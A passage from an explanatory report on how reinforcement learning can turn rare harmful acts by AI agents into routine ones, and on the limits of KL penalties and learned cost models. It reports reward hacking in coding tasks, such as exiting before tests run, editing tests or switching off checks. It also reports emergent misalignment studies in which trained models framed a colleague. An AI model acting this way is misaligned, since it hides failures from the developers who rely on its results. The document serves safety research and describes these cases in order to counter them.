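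Liu and colleagues propose sampling more rollouts as a remedy, but this would find rare cheats as readily as rare solutions. An act with a one-in-1,000 chance per rollout appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts and 40% of groups of 512.

### Evidence for larger changes

Other researchers think the limits that Yue and colleagues found come from short training or too little exploration. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training from several of the *BroRL* researchers, reportedly expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curricula, which set the order of the training problems.

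*BroRL* started with a ProRL model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps. Another 535 steps with 16 rollouts per problem raised its mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512 rollouts per problem, the score reached 63.03 in 191 steps, though this run drew nearly twice as many samples. Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from too few rollouts. But the gains are small, and the scores measure success on a single attempt, so they can't show whether the successful strategies were missing from the starting model or merely rare. In Yang's comparison, the whole gain of ProRL's second version on physics problems at the training length limit came from finishing more often.

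*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found some support for longer training. Most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the expected format. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

For safety, the more worrying evidence concerns behavior that training never rewarded. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from the company's production environments. The models could pass some of the tasks by cheating, and those that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).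 Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code had produced the same kind of emergent misalignment. A calculation based on which rollouts earn reward would not predict this misbehavior.

MacDiarmid and colleagues made the cheats easier to find by telling the models about them, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. The study is therefore evidence about what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but it provides little evidence about how often a model would find the cheats unaided.

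Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models: two from the Olmo 3 family and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. They used programming problems with three known cheats. To save computing, they removed any problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, but this left problems that weaker models would seldom solve without cheating.

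In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most of the settings tested. In the other version, the prompt did not mention the cheats, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 documents describing them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did. The gpt-oss models were evidently able to carry out the cheats, since they learned to when the prompt described them, but without that description they probably did not try them often enough for reward to reinforce them.

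The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. Among the Olmo models that had learned from documents, the overall misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that score came from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo model did so 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random seed. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, scores rose significantly in three of the models but fell significantly in the larger gpt-oss model.

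Cheating did not cause all of the misalignment. In the larger model of each family, training on the documents had already raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own work. The smaller Olmo model also became somewhat more misaligned when it trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The replication is good evidence that reward can make a known cheat common, even against instructions, but weaker evidence that cheating then spreads into general misconduct.

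### Why a small change can be dangerous

The dispute over new abilities leaves the safety question mostly open, because pass@k is insensitive to changes in how often a model acts harmfully when k is large. Suppose a starting policy commits some harmful act in 1% of rollouts. The chance that it does so at least once in 256 attempts is about 92%. If training raises the rate to 60%, that chance rises to nearly 100%. By the standard that Yue and colleagues apply to reasoning, the model has gained almost nothing because it could already commit the act, but in use it would do so 60 times as often.

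Average KL divergence can be just as misleading. In Shenfeld and colleagues' idealized case, the divergence on a task is the negative logarithm of the starting policy's chance of earning the reward. That is about 1.2 nats for an ordinary task on which the agent initially succeeds 30% of the time, and about 11.5 nats for an impossible task on which it initially finds a cheat once in 100,000 attempts. If one task in 1,000 is impossible, those tasks add only about 0.0115 nats to the average, or 1% of the total. After training, the agent cheats every time on the impossible tasks, but nearly all of the measured divergence comes from learning to do ordinary tasks well.

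Yang's results give reason to doubt that reinforcement learning often makes very rare acts common. If it did, trained models should solve many more problems than they do among those their starting models failed eight times in a row. But a solution to a physics problem usually works only on that problem, whereas a program that ends before the tests run might pass hundreds of different coding tasks, and each success would reinforce the same trick. Training is therefore more likely to amplify general-purpose shortcuts, such as switching off a check or taking over a machine, than solutions to particular problems.

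An agent can also do something practically new by combining familiar steps. Suppose a way around a restriction takes five steps, and the starting policy takes each one 10% of the time. The full sequence then has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If training raises each step to 80%, perhaps because each is useful in ordinary work, that chance rises to about 33%. Training would only have reweighted the individual steps, but an operator would see the agent do something it had almost never done before. The rise in some kinds of unauthorized activity during OpenAI's 2026 training runs could involve either process, or a change in the tasks.

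If training mostly reweights behavior the starting policy already produces, developers can look for dangerous shortcuts before training starts. They could run the starting policy many times on the training tasks, especially those it never solves honestly, and inspect every rollout that earns reward. About 300,000 rollouts would give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 act at least once. That is less than a fifth of the rollouts in a run of 1.6 million, though it is expensive when each rollout lasts for hours. Some dangerous sequences will become likely enough to find only after training has strengthened their individual steps, so developers would need to repeat the search during training.

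## Whether a KL penalty limits the drift

If rare harmful acts can become routine while the rest of an agent's behavior hardly changes, developers need a way to keep those acts rare. The usual candidate is the KL penalty, which reduces the agent's reward for diverging from a reference policy, normally the one it started from. The penalty slows overall drift, but it grows surprisingly little when a one-in-a-million act becomes common, and many developers have stopped using it.

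### What the penalty charges for

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training tries to maximize:

**expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)**

Each rollout has a probability under the trained policy and a probability under the reference. The KL divergence of whole rollouts is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, averaged over the trained policy's own rollouts. One nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7, and ten nats to a ratio of about 22,000. The penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat. According to the textbook, the penalty is there because a learned reward has errors, which a policy may exploit if it maximizes reward alone.

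As explained earlier, the best policy under this objective is the reference reweighted by reward. In full, the rule is:

**new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z**

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this formula, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the policy's divergence from the reweighted reference. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when the two policies are identical, so the reweighted reference is the optimum.

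When rewards run from 0 to 1, this rule can raise the odds of one rollout against another by a factor of at most exp(1/β). In the earlier example of a destructive shortcut, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the probability of a one-in-a-million act from about 2% to above 99%. Published values are often far smaller. *SpatialThinker* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions about where things are in images, used 0.01. That allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 10⁴³, so the penalty gives no protection on an impossible task. On tasks that honest attempts often solve, the cheat stays rare because it gets the same multiplier as the honest solutions. Training recipes scale their rewards differently, so their values of β are only roughly comparable.

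The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Developers usually estimate the divergence token by token from sampled text. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used the plain log ratio, which can be negative for a single token. DeepSeekMath used a variant that is never negative. Both estimates are correct on average, but that doesn't guarantee that they change the network's weights in the right direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that adding the DeepSeekMath variant directly to the training loss gives a biased update. In its tests on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the unbiased versions always scored higher. Those scores measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the biased version also let the model drift further.

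### What a budget of nats guarantees

Suppose a developer somehow keeps the total divergence of a rollout to at most *K* nats. An act has probability *p* under the reference, and we want the highest probability *q* that it could have under the trained policy. Sorting all rollouts into those that contain the act and those that don't can only lower the measured divergence, so *K* must be at least

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

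The parts that involve only *q*, which are *q* ln *q* and (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), never add up to less than −ln 2. The part that involves ln(1 − *p*) never lowers the total. Dropping it leaves *K* ≥ *q* ln(1/*p*) − ln 2, or

**q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)**

The table applies this to an act with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference. The last column solves the full expression instead of the simplified one.

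| Budget | Simple bound on *q* | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 12% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 77% | 76% |
| 20 nats | No limit | 100% |

Suppose an act has a probability *p* of one in a million under the reference policy. With a KL budget of one nat, the act can become about 95,000 times as common. With 13.8 nats, the agent can do it every time. The guarantee is weak because it depends on the logarithm of *p*. If the act were 1,000 times rarer under the reference, doing it every time would require only another 6.9 nats. A 10-nat budget guarantees that an act stays below 1% only if its reference probability is below about one in 10⁴³⁷.

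Best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, shows roughly how much search 10 nats of KL divergence allows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its divergence as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 10 nats when *n* is 60,000. An act with a one-in-60,000 chance per answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 60,000 answers, and the method will select it if it has the highest reward.

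These figures are upper limits on what a KL budget permits, not forecasts. Training will use part of the budget to make a harmful act more likely only if doing so raises reward more than other uses of the same budget would.

They also refer to the total divergence over a whole rollout, which equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences. Even 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 20,000 tokens. All of the divergence may also fall on one decision, such as whether to use somebody else's password, and averaging it with the other 19,999 tokens will hide it. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, averages its KL estimate over the length of the response. Unless a recipe also divides the reward by response length, the penalty for each nat shrinks relative to the reward as rollouts get longer.

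### Closeness to a model of a person

In practice, the reference model imitates people but gives some probability to actions those people would never take, so it is less trustworthy than assumed so far. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this makes the KL penalty unreliable for advanced agents.

Suppose a careful administrator never deletes a database without a backup. A limited record of her work can't establish that she never would, so a model trained on it to imitate her might give such a deletion a one-in-a-million chance. Imitation training penalizes a model heavily for ruling out something the person does, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something she never does. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the administrator, because the agent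 sometimes does what she never would.

Their first theorem shows that the problem is worse. The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behavior, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. After something happens that is new but simple to describe, some policy can earn close to the maximum reward while staying near the imitator, however safely the person behaved.

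The proof pairs every program the imitator considers with a twin that behaves identically until the new event occurs and then pursues reward. Because the event has never occurred, the two have made the same predictions, and past data cannot distinguish them. If the twin needs *Δ* more bits of code, it keeps at least 2^(−*Δ*) times the original's weight. Together, the twins therefore hold at least that share of the imitator's total weight. An agent that behaves as the twins do after the event diverges from the imitator by no more than *Δ* bits, or about 0.69*Δ* nats, over the rest of its existence.

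The extra code has to describe the reward, the event, the level of reward to aim for and a search procedure. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of this code small but give no figure. If all the extra code took 500 bits, the limit would be about 350 nats, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that a 10-nat budget would fail. But 350 nats over a million tokens is 0.00035 nats per token, which a developer watching the per-token average would probably not notice.

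More data hardly helps, because the bound doesn't depend on how much of the person's behavior the imitator has seen. More experience only means that the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe, and the paper proves that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

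### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network whose total KL divergence over the 256-token conversation could not exceed a set limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned much less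 than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once the conversation had gone silent, staying silent added very little KL divergence. Most of the 20-nat agent's divergence came near the beginning. That agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The 10-nat agent could not guarantee silence within its limit, but it used nearly all of its 10 nats trying.

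GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. In each cell, the first figure is how often it preferred the first-named teacher.

| Teachers compared | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

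When the researchers doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence.

They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, which is plausible, the 10-nat agent was further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. But nobody measured how real teachers behave.

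The experiment shows that a simple, inhuman habit can incur only a small KL penalty when the reference is a language model, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. According to the paper, the simplicity of silence did not come from its being optimal, so the results leave open whether reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple. The paper also states that the base model and the training were both too weak to validate the theorem directly, and that the theorem concerns an unrealistic learning algorithm.

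### An imitator that asks for help

The paper proposes keeping the KL constraint but replacing the reference with a new imitator. This imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the chance of deleting a database is 2%, 0.1% and 0% under three explanations, the imitator uses 0%. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

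As long as the true explanation is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do. The set can be made large enough to include the true explanation with any probability below 1. In the long run, the imitator's chance of asking for help also falls toward zero.

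Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so there are no experiments. Comparing several neural networks might approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. An agent held close to human behavior may also be unable to far outperform people. If the agent stops to ask, someone must be available to answer.

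A reference policy learned by imitation can be too confident as well as too uncertain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks with reference policies that neural networks had learned from expert demonstrations. In situations unlike those in the demonstrations, the networks became almost certain of their predictions, which were often poor. The KL penalty then became very large and pulled the agent toward those bad actions. Using a reference policy that became less certain in unfamiliar situations removed the problem. This fix has a safety trade-off, because a less certain reference also permits a wider range of actions.

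### When the reward is wrong

The penalty's original job was to stop agents from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Gao and colleagues measured those errors by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy models, and then trained policies to maximize the proxies' scores. The gold score at first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. They call this overoptimization. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

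**gold score = d(a − b ln d)**

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), so a developer who knew both numbers could stop there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

The penalty did little in these experiments except stop training sooner. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with it had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds generally, β limits how far a policy moves without making the direction of that movement safer. They also point out that well-targeted changes can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

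In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose an output that fools the reward model scores 10,000 and appears once in a million attempts. Producing it once in 1,000 attempts raises the average reward by about 10 but adds only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, a policy can favor outputs with ever larger errors, raising its average reward without limit while its divergence shrinks toward zero, and still be no more useful than the policy it started from.

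When the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the output's real quality, loosening the penalty makes the policy more useful without limit. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would overrate, and calculated that producing the best example 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors and quality are unrelated in practice, and say that the penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked.

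This failure does not arise on most coding tasks, because their reward is pass-or-fail and so can't be heavy-tailed. But the same mathematics applies to harm, which has no upper limit. If the severity of accidents is heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily large average harm even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small. Whether training produces such a policy depends on whether the worst accidents come from strategies that earn reward.

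Kwa and colleagues also describe a simple model in which a policy can change how good its ordinary answers are, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. Under a fixed KL budget, a policy that makes its exploits more extreme has to exploit less often or let its ordinary answers get worse. They argue that once the average reward is large, the policy gains much more reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse than by exploiting less often. They think such a policy would probably end up no more useful than the one it started from, however high its reward.

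### Other ways to measure distance

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose changing both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference. They would compare the situations two policies reach and the actions they take there, because many small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for saving money on insulin gives a simulated patient with diabetes slightly less than the normal dose at each step, and the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

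Some researchers measure the drift with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio of an act's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalizes large increases much more heavily. A chi-squared divergence of 1 implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats. A KL limit of 0.69 nats would let a one-in-a-million act reach about 6.8%, but a chi-squared limit of 1 holds it to about 0.1%, which is still 1,000 times its original rate.

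Their main theorem gives a guarantee that KL on actions lacks. Let *r* be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward, measured under the reference policy. In units of standard deviations,

**true gain ≥ (training-reward gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r**

If *r* is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the training reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. A developer can estimate this lower bound without observing the true reward during training, but the estimate requires knowing *r*.

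Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training agents on flawed rewards and scoring them on the true ones. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, at the best penalty strength they found for each method. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
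| Glucose control | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Traffic control | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chi-squared version did best on all four, but the table is also the strongest evidence for the ordinary KL penalty. Every policy ended up far worse than its reference without any penalty, but finished close to its reference or above it with a KL penalty on actions. Choosing the best strength for each method does make all of them look better than they would in practice, since a developer who can't observe the true reward wouldn't know which strength to choose.

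When a chatbot gives a single response, comparing situations adds nothing, so the two methods differ only in their formula. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the comparison to matter once language models use tools over many turns. But estimating the difference requires training a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart, and that network may be least accurate on the rarest situations.

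A chi-squared penalty doesn't always work better than a KL penalty. In *SpatialThinker*, a model trained with a chi-squared penalty of 0.01 did worse on several kinds of question than models trained with a KL penalty or no penalty, and the KL model did best overall. The comparison measured accuracy on image tasks at a single setting, so it provides little evidence about harmful behavior.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize how steeply reward changes with the policy, rather than the policy's distance from a reference policy. They chose this because they observed that exploits often sit on a sharp peak, where a slight change in the policy loses most of the reward. In their experiments with small language models, this penalty prevented a model from fooling an AI judge on mathematics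 problems and performed better than a KL penalty. Their theory doesn't rule out exploits on broad, flat peaks, and a shortcut that works in almost any form, such as switching off a checking program, might well be one.

KL has one clear advantage over total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not where it has gone. With a total variation limit of 0.01, an agent can do something in 1% of rollouts that the reference would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. A KL limit rules out actions the reference would never take, because the divergence is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the reference gives zero probability. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the same condition.

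The advantage is smaller with a real language model, which normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. Any one text that carries out an exploit may be extremely unlikely, but thousands of different texts may have the same effect, and their probabilities add up. Developers can make some acts impossible by removing a tool or blocking a command, but that protection would work without the penalty.

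### How developers use the penalty now

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described KL regularization as universal among the leading language models. That changed when developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, removed the penalty because a model learning to reason may move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaced the learned reward with a rule that checks the final answer, since learned rewards are prone to reward hacking. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other recipes without the penalty, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo. The developers of another, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty kept their model so close to the reference model that its mathematics scores stopped improving.

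In 2026, Ackermann and colleagues wrote that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo had dropped the KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve the result. These models are open, and companies that keep their training methods secret may do something different.

Even without the penalty, training on a model's own attempts tends to keep the policy fairly close to where it began. The argument from rule-based rewards is less convincing for agents. A rule that compares a number with the correct answer is hard to game, but the coding experiments on reward hacking showed that an agent that can edit the tests or exit before they run can pass without solving anything.

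Some developers still use a KL penalty, mostly for stability. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of just 0.0001 fixed this. *APO* (2025) found that a model without the penalty learned reasoning tasks faster, but its reasoning later declined, and it did worse on general tests throughout training. *CatalyticMLLM* keeps the penalty to prevent degraded language and "exploitative outputs", which is closer to a safety reason. None of these results measures whether the penalty keeps destructive actions rare, and a β of 0.0001 could hardly keep them rare.

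Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term could come to dominate a long training run until the model almost stopped changing, so its method periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same to keep the model from changing too much at once. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to work with databases, uses the model from the previous training stage as the reference for its last stage. That stage rewards only the final solution, to encourage exploration.

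If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts in one round but not in total. If every round reaches its optimum, *m* rounds with a penalty of β have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/*m*. Suppose a cheat has a starting probability of one in a million and is the only behavior that earns the reward of 1. With β at 1, a single round raises that probability to only 2.7 in a million. It reaches about 2% after 10 rounds and about 55% after 14, although no round moves the policy very far from its own reference. A developer who resets the reference could still measure the total drift by comparing each new version with the original starting policy, task by task and over whole rollouts.

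## Constraining training with learned cost models

A KL penalty discourages any change in an agent's behavior, harmful or not. A developer can instead penalize the harm itself, if something can recognize harm in each rollout. For language models, this is usually a cost model, which is trained to score how harmful an output or action is. The developer then limits the average cost, as in Safety Gym. This works well against harms that are common and easy to recognize, but much less well against rare and severe ones.

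### Adjusting the price of harm

Safety Gym's designers had programmed its costs by hand, but the constraint has the same form when the costs are learned. As *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) sets it out, the agent must

**maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d**

where *d* is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by training the agent on

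**reward − λ × (cost − d)**

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm updates the policy and then the price:

**new λ = λ + α × (average cost − d)**

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero. The step size α controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose an agent at a command line gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and a rollout has a cost of 1 if it destroys something the agent should have left alone. The limit is 0.02, or 2% of rollouts, α is 10, and λ starts at 0.5. The last column shows the net reward, under the updated λ, for a rollout that passes the tests but destroys something. It leaves out λ*d*, which is the same for every rollout.

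| Batch | Destructive rollouts | Change in λ | New λ | Reward minus price of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 × (0.10 − 0.02) = +0.8 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 5% | 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = +0.3 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1% | 10 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the first batch, the penalty is still 0.5, so a destructive success is worth 0.5 and an honest failure is worth 0. Training therefore favors destructive successes. From the second batch on, an honest failure is worth more than a destructive success.

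Penalizing cheats with a learned cost model helps on tasks that can only be solved by cheating, where a weak KL penalty gives no protection. If rewards are 0 and 1, any penalty above 1 makes a cheat score worse than an honest failure, however rare the cheat was at the start of training, as long as the cost model recognizes it.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They wanted to separate judgments of helpfulness from judgments of safety, which earlier training from human feedback had often combined. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed and well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. Someone who has to pick the better answer overall must weigh helpfulness against safety, and different people will weigh them differently.

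Paid annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and labeled it safe only if it raised no concern in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

A reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 88% that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The cost model was trained in the same way on the harmlessness rankings, but it was also trained on the safe and unsafe labels, which set zero as the boundary between the two. The model classifies an answer as harmful if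 its cost is positive and safe if its cost is negative.

Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. In the first round, λ started at 1 with a step size of 0.01. If the average cost stayed at 5, λ would rise to 1.05 after one update and 1.11 after two, and would double after 11. For the second and third rounds, they quadrupled the step size and lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 to leave a margin for error.

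The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each round, they collected and labeled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model with a KL penalty relative to the previous round's model. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Annotators judged that harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as considerably more helpful than the original.

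The fall reflects the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so it can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. A comparison within the first round isolates the multiplier's effect better. The researchers tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. Very low and very high weights improved one at the expense of the other.

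### What an average can hide

Dai and colleagues first formulated a stricter goal, that every answer should have a cost of at most zero. They constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that the weaker goal of limiting average cost can allow harmful answers. If a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though half the answers are harmful. They call this "safety compensation" because very safe answers make up for unsafe ones.

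RePO replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers above then average 2.5, so the model has to fix the harmful one. The penalty for harm rises with every violation up to a fixed maximum and never falls. The table gives the share of answers each judge considered safe.

| Starting model | Training | Cost model's judgment | GPT-4's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44% | 24% |
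| | Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% |
| | RePO | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% |
| | RePO | 91% | 69% |

RePO did better in every comparison. GPT-4's judgment is more independent, because Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and evaluation. But the GPT-4 and cost-model evaluations mostly used different prompts, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure how much training exploited the cost model.

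Compensation can happen even when costs are only 0 or 1, because an agent can concentrate its violations in one kind of task. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.02 and 1% of tasks have no honest solution. An agent that cheats on all of those tasks and behaves perfectly on the rest has an average cost of 0.01. This is within the limit, so λ falls toward zero and nothing discourages the cheating. Separate limits for different kinds of task would help, but only if the developer knew which kinds to separate.

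A limit of zero would close this loophole but is harder to train with. According to *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), the alternating updates converge under a regularity condition. The usual form of this condition requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero and costs are never negative. This is one reason Peng and colleagues replace the true Lagrange multiplier with a penalty that only rises.

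### Testing the average before release

A measured average can also be wrong by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train the model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds to the average cost a margin that grows with the spread of the costs. They then run the trained model on prompts they had set aside and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can fall back on the original model.

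The developer chooses the maximum probability that the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost is too high, and this bound holds under the paper's statistical assumptions. With the bound set at 10%, the algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials include no example of the algorithm rejecting an unsafe model.

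The guarantee covers the average cost assigned by the cost model on prompts like those in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens if users start asking different things. It also provides little assurance about rare catastrophes. One of their experiments used 4,000 prompts in the final test. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per prompt would have about a 0.4% chance of appearing in a test of that size, and if it didn't appear, it would affect neither the measured average nor the margin.

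Later methods have changed other parts of the procedure. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for a low average cost to hide a few very bad outcomes. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. One motivation for simpler methods is that Safe RLHF has to train three models, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out.

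### Using a price with GRPO

Developers who train with GRPO have to be careful about whether they subtract the cost penalty before or after standardizing rewards. In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, one cheats and earns 1 while the rest fail. If the cheat has a cost of 1 and the developer subtracts λ × cost from the reward before standardizing, the cheat's advantage is about +3.9 for any λ below 1 and −3.9 for any λ above 1. Moving λ from slightly below 1 to slightly above it therefore reverses the direction of training at full strength.

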